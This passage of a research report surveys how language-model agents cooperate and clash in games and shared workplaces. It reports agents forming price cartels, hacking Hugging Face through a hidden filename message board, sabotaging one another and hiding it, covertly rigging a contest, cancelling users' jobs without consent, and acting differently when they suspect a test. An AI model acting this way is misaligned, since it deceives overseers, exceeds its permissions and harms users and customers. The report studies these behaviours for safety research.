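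Another difficulty is that the models often recognise that they are in a simulation. Both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 sometimes reasoned that their actions would hurt no real people. They could therefore behave worse in the Arena than they would in a real business, or better if they suspect that someone is grading them.

GPT-5.5's results are evidence that a model can win without cheating. It beat Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the Arena, and in the five runs with Fable 5 it never accepted a cartel. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics. Altman has an interest in saying so, but Andon Labs' results are consistent with his claim. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the $2.15 price and then broke it.

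### Three kinds of joint training and how each can fail

Developers could respond to cases like Claude's by training agents to cooperate instead, but Anderson argues that each way of rewarding agents in a group encourages a different kind of failure.

Fully cooperative training may make agents too willing to go along with one another. Anderson gives the example of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. They coordinated through a message board hidden in filenames, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that subagent training, in which agents learn to work under an orchestrating agent, played an important role in making them defer to others. An agent that has learned to accept tasks from another agent may not be good at telling its proper supervisor from a stranger on a message board.

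That explanation is plausible but not settled. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged the cheating without being its original cause. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training. If that training explained both cases, Anderson would be less worried than if agents were learning to coordinate as a general strategy for getting high rewards.

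Cooperative training may also make agents harder to supervise. If they have to finish a joint task with limited text and time, training may favor terse messages that people can't easily read.

A developer might instead reward each agent for its own contribution to a group's work. Agents then gain by looking more useful than the others. Anderson expects this to encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide work so that nobody else can take it over. In a shared research project, for example, an agent might write code that its colleagues can't follow. He offers no observed case of this, but the incentive is the same as in Schaffer's model, where success is measured relative to the group and so everyone else's success counts against an agent. Free-riding can also arise without such a reward. Mao and Perrault's idle cook emerged when both cooks received the team's full reward,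 and measuring individual contributions is one of the more obvious ways to discourage free-riding.

Anderson expects competitive training to produce conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. His main evidence is the Claude case, along with an experiment in which coding agents with incompatible goals sabotaged one another. He also warns that an agent that learns to resist manipulation by other agents may become more attached to its current goal, and so less willing to let people correct it. The vending results for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 don't test this, because they concern how the models treated suppliers, customers and competitors, not whether they accepted correction from their developers.

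Penalising bad behaviour during training may not stop it. Anderson warns that if lying or colluding still earns a high reward, adding another model to catch it pressures the first model to do it more subtly, or to collude with other agents to hide it from the grader. Advantage Alignment changes what is reinforced, so that training no longer favours exploiting a partner that reciprocates. But it requires knowing every agent's reward during training, and a company preparing an agent for a real market can't get that information from its competitors.

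## How language-model agents treat one another in games and shared workplaces

Once developers release a model, they have little control over which other agents it interacts with. Researchers have therefore had finished models interact, without further training, and recorded how they treat one another. Some of these experiments are games with exact payoffs, and others imitate a workplace where agents share code, a budget or a calendar.

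### Making cooperation the selfish choice

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four social dilemmas, and told every model to maximise its own points. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a three-player public goods game, a player who contributed gave up 1 point, and each of the three players, including the contributor, received 1/2 point. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, but the player who named it got $2 extra and the other lost $2, so each could gain by naming a price a dollar below the other's. In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest and the other chose whether to share the return.

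When the models played each game only once, nearly all of them chose the selfish action almost every time. The exception was the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. These results are little evidence of the models' attitudes, because even a model with plenty of goodwill would choose the selfish action if it followed the prompt.

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish player. The prisoner's dilemma shows how each one works.

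- **Repetition.** The same players meet again after each round with a probability of 80%. Suppose a partner stops cooperating for good after one defection. Defecting at once then earns 3 points and 1 in each later round, an average total of 7, while cooperating throughout earns an average of 10.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see what a new partner did in recent rounds.
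- **Mediation.** A player can hand its move to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. A good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with its own copy follows the same logic.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a defector has to pay a cooperator 2 points, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

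The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps in which a simulated population of users switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
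| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the large differences come from how the models used them. The models used reputation badly. They sensibly defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent therefore had little reason to earn a good reputation. Showing the models more of the history did not help, although the difference between the two versions is well within the margin of error.

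Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models, as it would have removed the well-meaning agents in Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's populations. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it pushed cooperation close to the maximum. Part of this gain came from removing models that played badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes worked out the best action and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

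A model could also lower its own score by being too generous. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, while a version of Gemini 3 Flash that didn't reason before answering averaged 1.14. A score above 1 is possible because contracts move points from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. The problem mostly disappeared once selection had made the occasional defectors rarer.

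Contracts and mediators worked best, but they need someone to enforce them. The learners that Hughes and colleagues trained on the Gifting game also needed an enforcer. Of the mechanisms that worked well, only repetition needs no outside authority, but it requires meeting the same partner again.

### Telling hundreds of agents to be selfish or public-spirited

Users will often set an agent's attitude with a few words in a prompt. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such words in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three 20-round games. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one. Each model described its strategy in plain language and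 then turned it into a program. The experimenters collected 9,216 of these programs and could run groups of up to 256 players without querying the models again. Players couldn't communicate, and each saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and each player can take a normal or double share. If everyone takes a double share in the first round, nothing is left.

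Different models given the same instruction wrote programs that behaved differently. Willis and colleagues checked each program against every possible history of a short four-player game. In the public goods game, collective programs by Claude and GPT cooperated in 68% and 67% of cases, but Gemini's did so in only 39%. A typical collective program by Gemini cooperated only if all three other players had just done so, while those by Claude and GPT were closer to requiring one. But in groups made up entirely of selfish programs, Gemini's did far better than the others', keeping most of the benefits of the public good, while GPT's earned close to the lowest total possible. A developer who tested only the collective prompt would therefore have picked the wrong model for a setting where many users ask for selfish programs.

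Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who compared results and tended to copy the model and attitude of someone who had earned more. The table shows where these populations settled. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
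| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Group size affects cooperation for two reasons. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 1/2 in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64, so free-riding saves more in the larger group. Chance also helps cooperators in small groups. If half the users choose the collective attitude, one in 16 groups of four will be made up entirely of these users, and they will earn enough for others to copy them. This will almost never happen in a group of 64.

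These populations had only one of the mechanisms in *CoopEval*, repetition, and anonymity weakened it. Nobody could identify a free-rider, punish one individually or sign a contract, and the programs changed during a game only as their own rules dictated. The results also depend on how strongly users respond to differences in payoff. They are best read as showing what happens when many anonymous agents share something and no one has set up rules.

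### A river to clean and an orchard to share

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adapts Cleanup and Harvest, the games from the experiments with small learners, for language models. The agents had to discover some of the rules as they played. In the new Cleanup, an agent needed the right combination of tools to remove each kind of waste from the river. In Harvest, apples differed in value by colour and ripeness. The map and the hidden rules stayed the same for five trials of up to 400 steps. Agents could keep notes between trials, but they couldn't talk, and each saw only its own score.

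Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies. Most teams improved after the first trial, once they had worked out how to use the tools. Then, in nearly every team, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, the total amount of cleaning stayed high, so these teams had divided the work. Claude agents watched which tools the others carried and picked complementary ones. Copies that can observe one another and take notes can evidently divide the work, whereas the small models that Mao and Perrault trained could not do so in Cleanup when all of them had the same weights.

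Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, as their agents learned to free-ride. One GPT-6 Luna agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Each agent saw only the apples it ate, so it could easily credit a good trial to its own harvesting.

No team in Harvest kept its orchard alive for a whole trial. Claude's orchards lasted the longest, and its agents earned 13.5 points each, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Restraint explains only part of this lead, because Claude's agents also picked 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 35% to 52% for the other models, even though most of the other models' agents knew about as much about what each apple was worth. Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial and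 died sooner in later ones, because its agents concluded from experience that the others would take any apples they left.

The experimenters then formed mixed teams with one agent from each of five models. In Cleanup, the Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had among its own copies. In Harvest, the Claude agent gave up conserving apples, writing, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The orchard died as quickly as it did in the other models' single-model teams.

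The incentives of the two games are enough to explain both results, without reading the first as goodwill and the second as its loss. Guo and colleagues measured these incentives by prompting some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In Harvest, the selfish agents earned more, however many of the others were cooperative. In Cleanup, no apples grow unless someone cleans the river, and a lone cooperator among selfish agents earned more than the selfish agents would have earned with no cooperator. So even a completely selfish agent should clean the river if its teammates refuse to. Each comparison rests on only three maps per game.

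One Claude agent in Harvest tried to punish the agent that was stripping the orchard, but noted that zapping it "once or twice did not stop it". In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, the envious agent that protected the orchard had a stronger punishment, because each fine took 50 points from its target and the targets were still learning. A zap in the new version deducts no points and only removes an agent for 12 steps.

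### Three copies with incompatible instructions

In these games, the experimenters decided in advance what the agents could do to one another. Anthropic set up a less restricted conflict, based on behaviour it had seen in real use, and published the results in August 2026. In each run, three copies of one Claude model worked as coding agents, each on its own virtual machine. All three had instructions to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had to use a different new programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic left the agents alone for four hours in each run and did 120 runs with each model.

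As soon as the agents began undoing one another's work, they assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. Copies of every model tested then began sabotaging the others while protecting their own work. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised what they had done, and they grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate. A run counted as a truce if all three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict. Some runs reached no settlement within the four hours.

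Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 (98%) ended in a truce.

Many truces began when an agent realised that the others were following their own instructions and not trying to harm it. The agents left each other messages, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

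Nobody had built hostility into these agents. Each had a task that it couldn't finish while the others continued with theirs, and an agent that gives no weight to the others has reason to remove them if they are in its way. The agents also misread one another's motives, much like the warehouse robot that mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for an attempt to push in. Once they understood the situation, they often stopped and repaired the damage, which a spiteful agent would have had no reason to do. This suggests that they sabotaged one another to finish their tasks, and partly through a misunderstanding.

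Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness is separate from other capabilities. The agents' behaviour during the conflicts supports this, even though the newest model reached the most truces. Mythos models often succeeded in locking the others out before settling the conflict peacefully, and in some runs an agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated. Greater skill made the agents faster and more effective at using force, but their judgement about when to stop did not always improve as much. On a real company's servers, a lockout could do a lot of damage before the agents reached a truce.

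Agents can also reach a truce that overrides their users' instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let that motive show. It won, and the other two agents accepted the result, even though their users had asked for other languages.

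### When copies think alike

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. All bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut one another until their prices are close to wholesale. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One said in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

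After losing their communication channel, the agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. When the agents are copies of one model, it is hard to tell whether they silently agreed on a price or each calculated the same one, but customers pay the same either way. Explicit price-fixing doesn't require copies, since models from different companies formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

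Copies of a model tend to act alike, which can also ruin cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which left them all worse off. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Each tried to get ahead by asking more often, up to 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Alger and Weibull's moral agents, which do what would be best if everybody did the same, would have avoided this. These agents didn't reason that way, even though copies of one model are well placed to do so.

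Agents struggled to work together even when their goals didn't conflict. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, made clashing changes, and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by not editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Counting only the clashes would have made Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview look like good collaborators, when they had mostly stopped collaborating. Similarly, a good team score hid the idle cook in Mao and Perrault's kitchen.

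Groups also failed to use what their members knew. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The agents in these groups needed to speak up and to take a lone dissenter seriously. More goodwill would not have helped, because they already wanted the same thing.

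### Agents that work for different people

In most workplaces, agents will have different users whose wishes partly conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared using a single agent to act for all such users with giving each user their own agent, where the agents could message one another. The comparison used 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

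In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI jobs that was too small to run them all. In the second, four programmers wanted their fixes added to a product before a deadline, but there was too little testing capacity for all four. In the third, patients with urgent problems called a clinic that had no free appointments, so booking one meant moving another patient. For two models, the table shows the value achieved in the first two settings as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

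| Setting and model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' deadline, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Programmers' deadline, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The result was similar in a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. The single agent fulfilled one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

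Much of the loss came from agents that did too little. With 4 researchers, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something with the budget. With 16 researchers, only 10% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 25% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did. At the clinic, agents that failed to get an urgent patient seen in time were deferring to strangers at the expense of the people they worked for. Opus 5 agents had usually booked a later day because they wouldn't move a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer the patient a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

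In the budget setting, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and none for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. If one agent cancels another's unimportant job to make room for an urgent one, the group gains. Paliskara and colleagues still treat unapproved cancellations as a fault, because users would not want them.

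Clear rules about who comes first made a large difference. When the experimenters told every clinic agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on relevant information from any caller, and book before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's. The programmers' agents reached 97% of the best possible value when they had the release manager's list of priorities and a team leader who said which fix to drop. Messaging one another didn't reliably help. Opus 5's clinic agents did better without it, at 81% against 70% on the runs that allow a comparison, though they could still read shared notes on each patient.

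Teams can also take less care over safety than a single agent. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on software projects, such as a system for spotting sepsis in hospital patients, and on consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's job. The safety gap between teams and single agents showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably close the gap, but making one agent responsible for safety did, as did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements.

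Agents can cooperate too much as well as too little. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how on earth did openai train a model that is more loyal* reports that in the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents the company had meant to work separately cooperated, and some gave up their own success for the group's.

### What games and workplaces can each show

In a game, we can calculate what a selfish agent would do, which is how we know that the Claude agent's cleaning needn't have been generous. We can't do the same for the coding conflict, because the agents had no scores and nobody knows how much each one valued finishing its task. The workplace experiments therefore rely on judgement. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether an agent in the budget setting had consented to losing its job.

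Shared workplaces can reveal actions that no game designer would have included. A prisoner's dilemma has no move for apologising, asking a person or proposing a contest whose rules favour one side. These actions decided how the coding conflict ended, so a model's rate of cooperation in a matrix game is a poor guide to what it would do in such a conflict.

Most of the workplace results come from copies of a single model, which could bias them in either direction. Three copies may find a truce more easily because each can guess what the others will accept, but they may also escalate together. In tests by Cassel and colleagues, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family. This would make truces more likely between copies than between models from rival companies, provided the agents know which models they are dealing with. In *OpenSocialJax*, replacing four copies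 with four other models ended Claude's restraint. Repeating the coding conflict with agents from three companies would show how much of the 98% carries over.

Models may also behave differently when they notice a test. A table of payoffs is easy to recognise as one, and the prisoner's dilemma appears in many of the texts that models have trained on. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this familiarity is one reason the models did best in that game, and Piche and colleagues removed the game's name because of it. A simulated workplace is less obvious, but models do recognise some simulations, as Claude did when it reasoned that its conduct in a vending-machine business would hurt no real people. The coding conflict is unlikely to exist only in the laboratory, because Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour in real use, though the share of truces could be different there. Some situations,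 such as a nuclear crisis, can only be tested safely in a game.

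## Whether built-in hostility leads to conflict

A developer might make an agent hostile deliberately, to win better terms from rivals, or by accident. Macé and colleagues argue that developers should try to prevent spite in AI systems even if they fail to give those systems the goals people want. Their premises are that training can produce spite, that spite tends to last, that spiteful agents do more harm than selfish ones, and that developers can make spite less likely with reasonable effort.

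Spite should last because agents generally protect what they value. An agent that wants its rivals to fail has a reason to resist any change that would remove that desire, since its rivals would then do better. It has no such reason to protect a tactic, and will drop one when another works better.

### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues look to human behaviour for clues about which kinds of spite training might produce.

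| Target of the spite | How common it is in people | Training that might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Rare | Many zero-sum games |
| Those who seem to have done wrong | Nearly universal | Games in which harsh punishment keeps others in line |
| Members of another group | Fairly widespread, and a factor in genocides | Contests between groups over scarce resources, or selection of the best group |

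They describe four ways training could favour spite. One is that spite can work as a commitment. If other agents believe an agent will accept heavy losses in a conflict, they give in to it more readily, and training then reinforces whatever made it willing to accept those losses. The hostile seller that made its rival bring less to market gained this way.

Spite can also be an easy way to get a high score, even if no other agent reacts to it. For example, an agent trained for long enough under selection by rank may come to value a rival's losses for their own sake.

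Agents could also learn spite from people. A model that imitates someone who often retaliates even when it leaves them worse off may learn the motive as well as the behaviour. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how far their interests conflict, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error. A model trained on records of their negotiations could therefore learn to fight over gains it could have shared.

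Finally, training can have results that nobody would predict from its incentives. Macé and colleagues give the example of religions that condemn sinners to eternal torment. Punishing wrongdoers is obviously useful, but nobody would predict a belief in endless punishment from that alone.

### Why hostile agents find it harder to settle

A spiteful agent could do harm just because it wants to. It could also get into damaging conflicts that selfish agents would have settled, as a simple bargaining problem shows.

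Suppose two agents have to divide 100. If they don't agree, they fight, which destroys 20 and leaves each with 40 on average. An agent with weight *a* on the other's payoff prefers a share of *x* to fighting if

*x* + *a*(100 − *x*) > 40 + 40*a*.

For any *a* below 1, this means that *x* must be greater than

60 − 20/(1 − *a*).

A selfish agent therefore accepts anything above 40. Two selfish agents both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to a fight, a range 20 wide. At *a* = −0.5, each insists on at least about 46.7, because it counts part of the other's gain from a deal as a loss to itself.

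| Weights | Lowest shares they accept | Width of the range of deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 20 and 20 | 60 |
| 0 and 0 | 40 and 40 | 20 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 46.7 and 46.7 | 6.7 |
| −1 and −1 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| −1 and 0 | 50 and 40 | 10 |

At *a* = −1, the only remaining deal is an equal split, which is no better for either agent than fighting. If both weights are below −1, no deal is possible.

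Making the fight more destructive normally makes agents keener to settle. For two agents with the same weight, the width of the range is

(amount the fight destroys) × (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*).

If the fight destroyed 80 instead of 20, the range would be 80 wide for two selfish agents and about 27 wide for two agents at −0.5. At −1 the width is zero however much the fight destroys. Such agents care only about the difference between their payoffs, so a fight that leaves both with nothing is as good to them as splitting everything equally.

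A narrower range leaves less room for error. An agent that proposes 50–50 to a selfish agent can misjudge that agent's limit by almost 10 points and still get a deal. If the other agent's weight is −0.5, the margin is only 3.3 points.

Agents also risk a fight when they don't know whether the other agent is hostile. Suppose a selfish agent makes one offer, and a rejection means a fight. The other agent is either selfish and accepts 40, or hostile, with a weight of −1, and accepts only 50. (Assume that agents accept an offer that is exactly as good as fighting.) Offering 50 guarantees the proposer 50. Offering 40 leaves it with 60 if the other agent is selfish, and with 40 from the fight if the other agent is hostile. If *p* is the probability that the other agent is hostile, the low offer brings 60 − 20*p* on average, which is better than 50 whenever *p* is below 1/2.

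If 30% of agents are hostile, a selfish proposer will therefore make the low offer, which leads to a fight 30% of the time. If it could tell which agents were hostile, it would offer them 50 and never have to fight.

A hostile proposer is even more willing to risk a fight. With a weight of *a*, it prefers the low offer when *p* is below (1 − *a*)/2, so the threshold rises from 1/2 at *a* = 0 to 3/4 at *a* = −0.5 and 1 at *a* = −1. At *a* = −1, the proposer makes the low offer unless certain the other agent is hostile, because a fight leaves it no further behind its rival than an equal split would.

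Macé and colleagues add that spite could stop AI systems with good goals from allying against systems with bad ones. But they say a conflict between AI systems makes the future much worse for people only if at least one of those systems is pursuing what people want, because otherwise the systems would ignore human wishes whether they fought or not.

### Better terms through hostility

The same numbers can also be used to argue for hostility. When an agent at −1 bargains with a selfish one, the possible deals give the hostile agent between 50 and 60 points. At the midpoint, the hostile agent gets 55 and the selfish one 45, whereas two selfish agents would get 50 each. A developer who removes hostility from its own agent therefore gives up 5 points against a selfish rival and lets a hostile rival take the larger share.

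If both developers choose hostility, their agents get 50 each when they find the one acceptable split and 40 each when they fight. Against a hostile rival, a hostile agent does better than a selfish one only if fights break out less than half the time. If fights are more common, the developers are playing a game of chicken, in which each wants a hostile agent only if the other doesn't have one.

Macé and colleagues accept that an AI system that seems less spiteful may get worse offers, but they expect the effect to be small, because rivals may not know what the system wants or may already have committed to their demands. As in the quantity market, a system gets no better terms from hostility that its rival can't see. Macé and colleagues also expect their proposals to matter mainly if developers have already failed to give a system good goals. People lose little if such a system becomes easier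 to exploit.

The point about visibility weakens part of their case. Spite works as a commitment only if rivals can see it, so wherever developers have reason to fear that training will favour spite as a commitment, they also have reason to fear that removing it will invite exploitation. The other three ways of producing spite don't depend on rivals seeing it.

### Deterrence without spite

An agent can refuse a bad deal without wanting to harm anyone. A selfish agent that expects to bargain many times may reject an offer of 45 points and lose 5 points now because it thinks the refusal will bring offers of 50 later. A spiteful agent would reject the same offer even if nobody would hear about it.

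Advantage Alignment, the method Piche and colleagues used, gives language models this kind of protection. But it reinforces some retaliation that lowers the model's own score, so it could conceivably teach a model to value retaliation for its own sake.

Something similar may have happened in human evolution. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review of research on revenge by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand. People often mention deterrence when researchers ask why they took revenge. But they choose punishments more to match the offence than to prevent another, and in experiments they punish partners they know they won't meet again. Deterrence may explain why vengefulness evolved, even though it isn't what vengeful people want.

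Training can also leave punishments harsher than they need to be. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If the other player responds with two rounds of mutual defection, the defector loses 4, which is enough to deter a patient player. A threat to defect forever also deters such a player. As long as nobody defects, agents that make either threat earn the same, so training doesn't favor the milder one. Their payoffs differ only after a mistake, when each player loses 4 in total under the milder punishment and 2 in every remaining round under the harsher one.

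Hammond and colleagues accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish defectors, but they call vengefulness a crude way to do this and prefer carefully calibrated punishments. Calibration is hard because a threat deters only if the agent will carry it out even when doing so no longer helps. Macé and colleagues suggest that an ideal agent might choose its punishments in advance and stick to them, but they doubt that developers could reliably train such an agent.

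Such an agent would punish a defector even in the last round of a game, as a vengeful agent would. But it would have no reason to punish more than its policy required, or to do secret harm, which can't deter anyone.

### Whether competition selects for hostile agents

Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could shape AI agents more than their designers' intentions do. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because developers build many versions and copy the ones that succeed. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour and that a generation of AI agents could last minutes instead of decades.

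This selfishness does not require malice. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then more ready to mate with them. In this report's terms, Hendrycks's argument predicts agents that place a weight of about zero on others, rather than a negative one. Such agents can still be dangerous. The coding agents that sabotaged one another apparently did so because the others were in the way.

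Selection for spite needs an extra condition, such as a rule that rewards success relative to others. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution gave people vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders, and that training could do the same to AI agents if developers select them by relative performance or have them compete for a limited resource. They say it is still largely an open question whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict than absolute ones.

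Experiments suggest that the effects of competition vary. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that repeated play and self-criticism made language models bargain more aggressively. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a social dilemma over several generations, with each generation able to inherit successful strategies. The same selection process led to different results depending on the model. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%.

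Competition between groups can support cooperation. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that repeated meetings and rivalry between groups helped two of three models, Qwen3 and Phi4, keep cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The third, Cogito, was more cooperative overall, perhaps because it understood the game less well. The models were already trained, so the results are little evidence of what training under such rivalry would do.

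In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development resembles animal breeding more than evolution in the wild. People decide which systems to copy, and they can select for obedience, as breeders did with many dogs. Competition doesn't have to undermine this selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators demand it.

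The comparison with airlines does not fully fit hostility between agents, because passengers share the risk of a crash, while the people who use a hostile agent may gain from the harm it does to others. A company that buys a bargaining agent may prefer one that gets 55 out of 100 to one that gets 50. Customer choice would then favour hostility, unless the law made owners pay for the damage or other agents refused to deal with agents known to be hostile.

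Boudry and Friederich concede that breeders can also select for aggression, and that an army might do so with AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control, as feral animals do, could pose a grave danger. A system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. They answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so hiding selfishness can't explain how selection would make it selfish. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help a developer whose system has become selfish for some other reason.

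One such reason could be instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents would seek power and self-preservation even without natural selection, because both help with almost any goal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this idea relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related.

Commercial pressure may also explain less about a model's character than Hendrycks's argument suggests. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that language models have strong and stable preferences about how to spend their time, many of which don't seem to come from deliberate training or the companies' economic incentives. For example, the models prefer abstract reflection to troubleshooting, even though many of them were trained heavily on coding. This makes it more plausible that training could produce spite that nobody intended and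 that has no commercial benefit.

### Restraint under a deadline

If hostility is dangerous, a developer might try to build in restraint instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew about the accident.

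In nine games the leaders had no explicit deadline, and in twelve they did. The table leaves out the three games between copies.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

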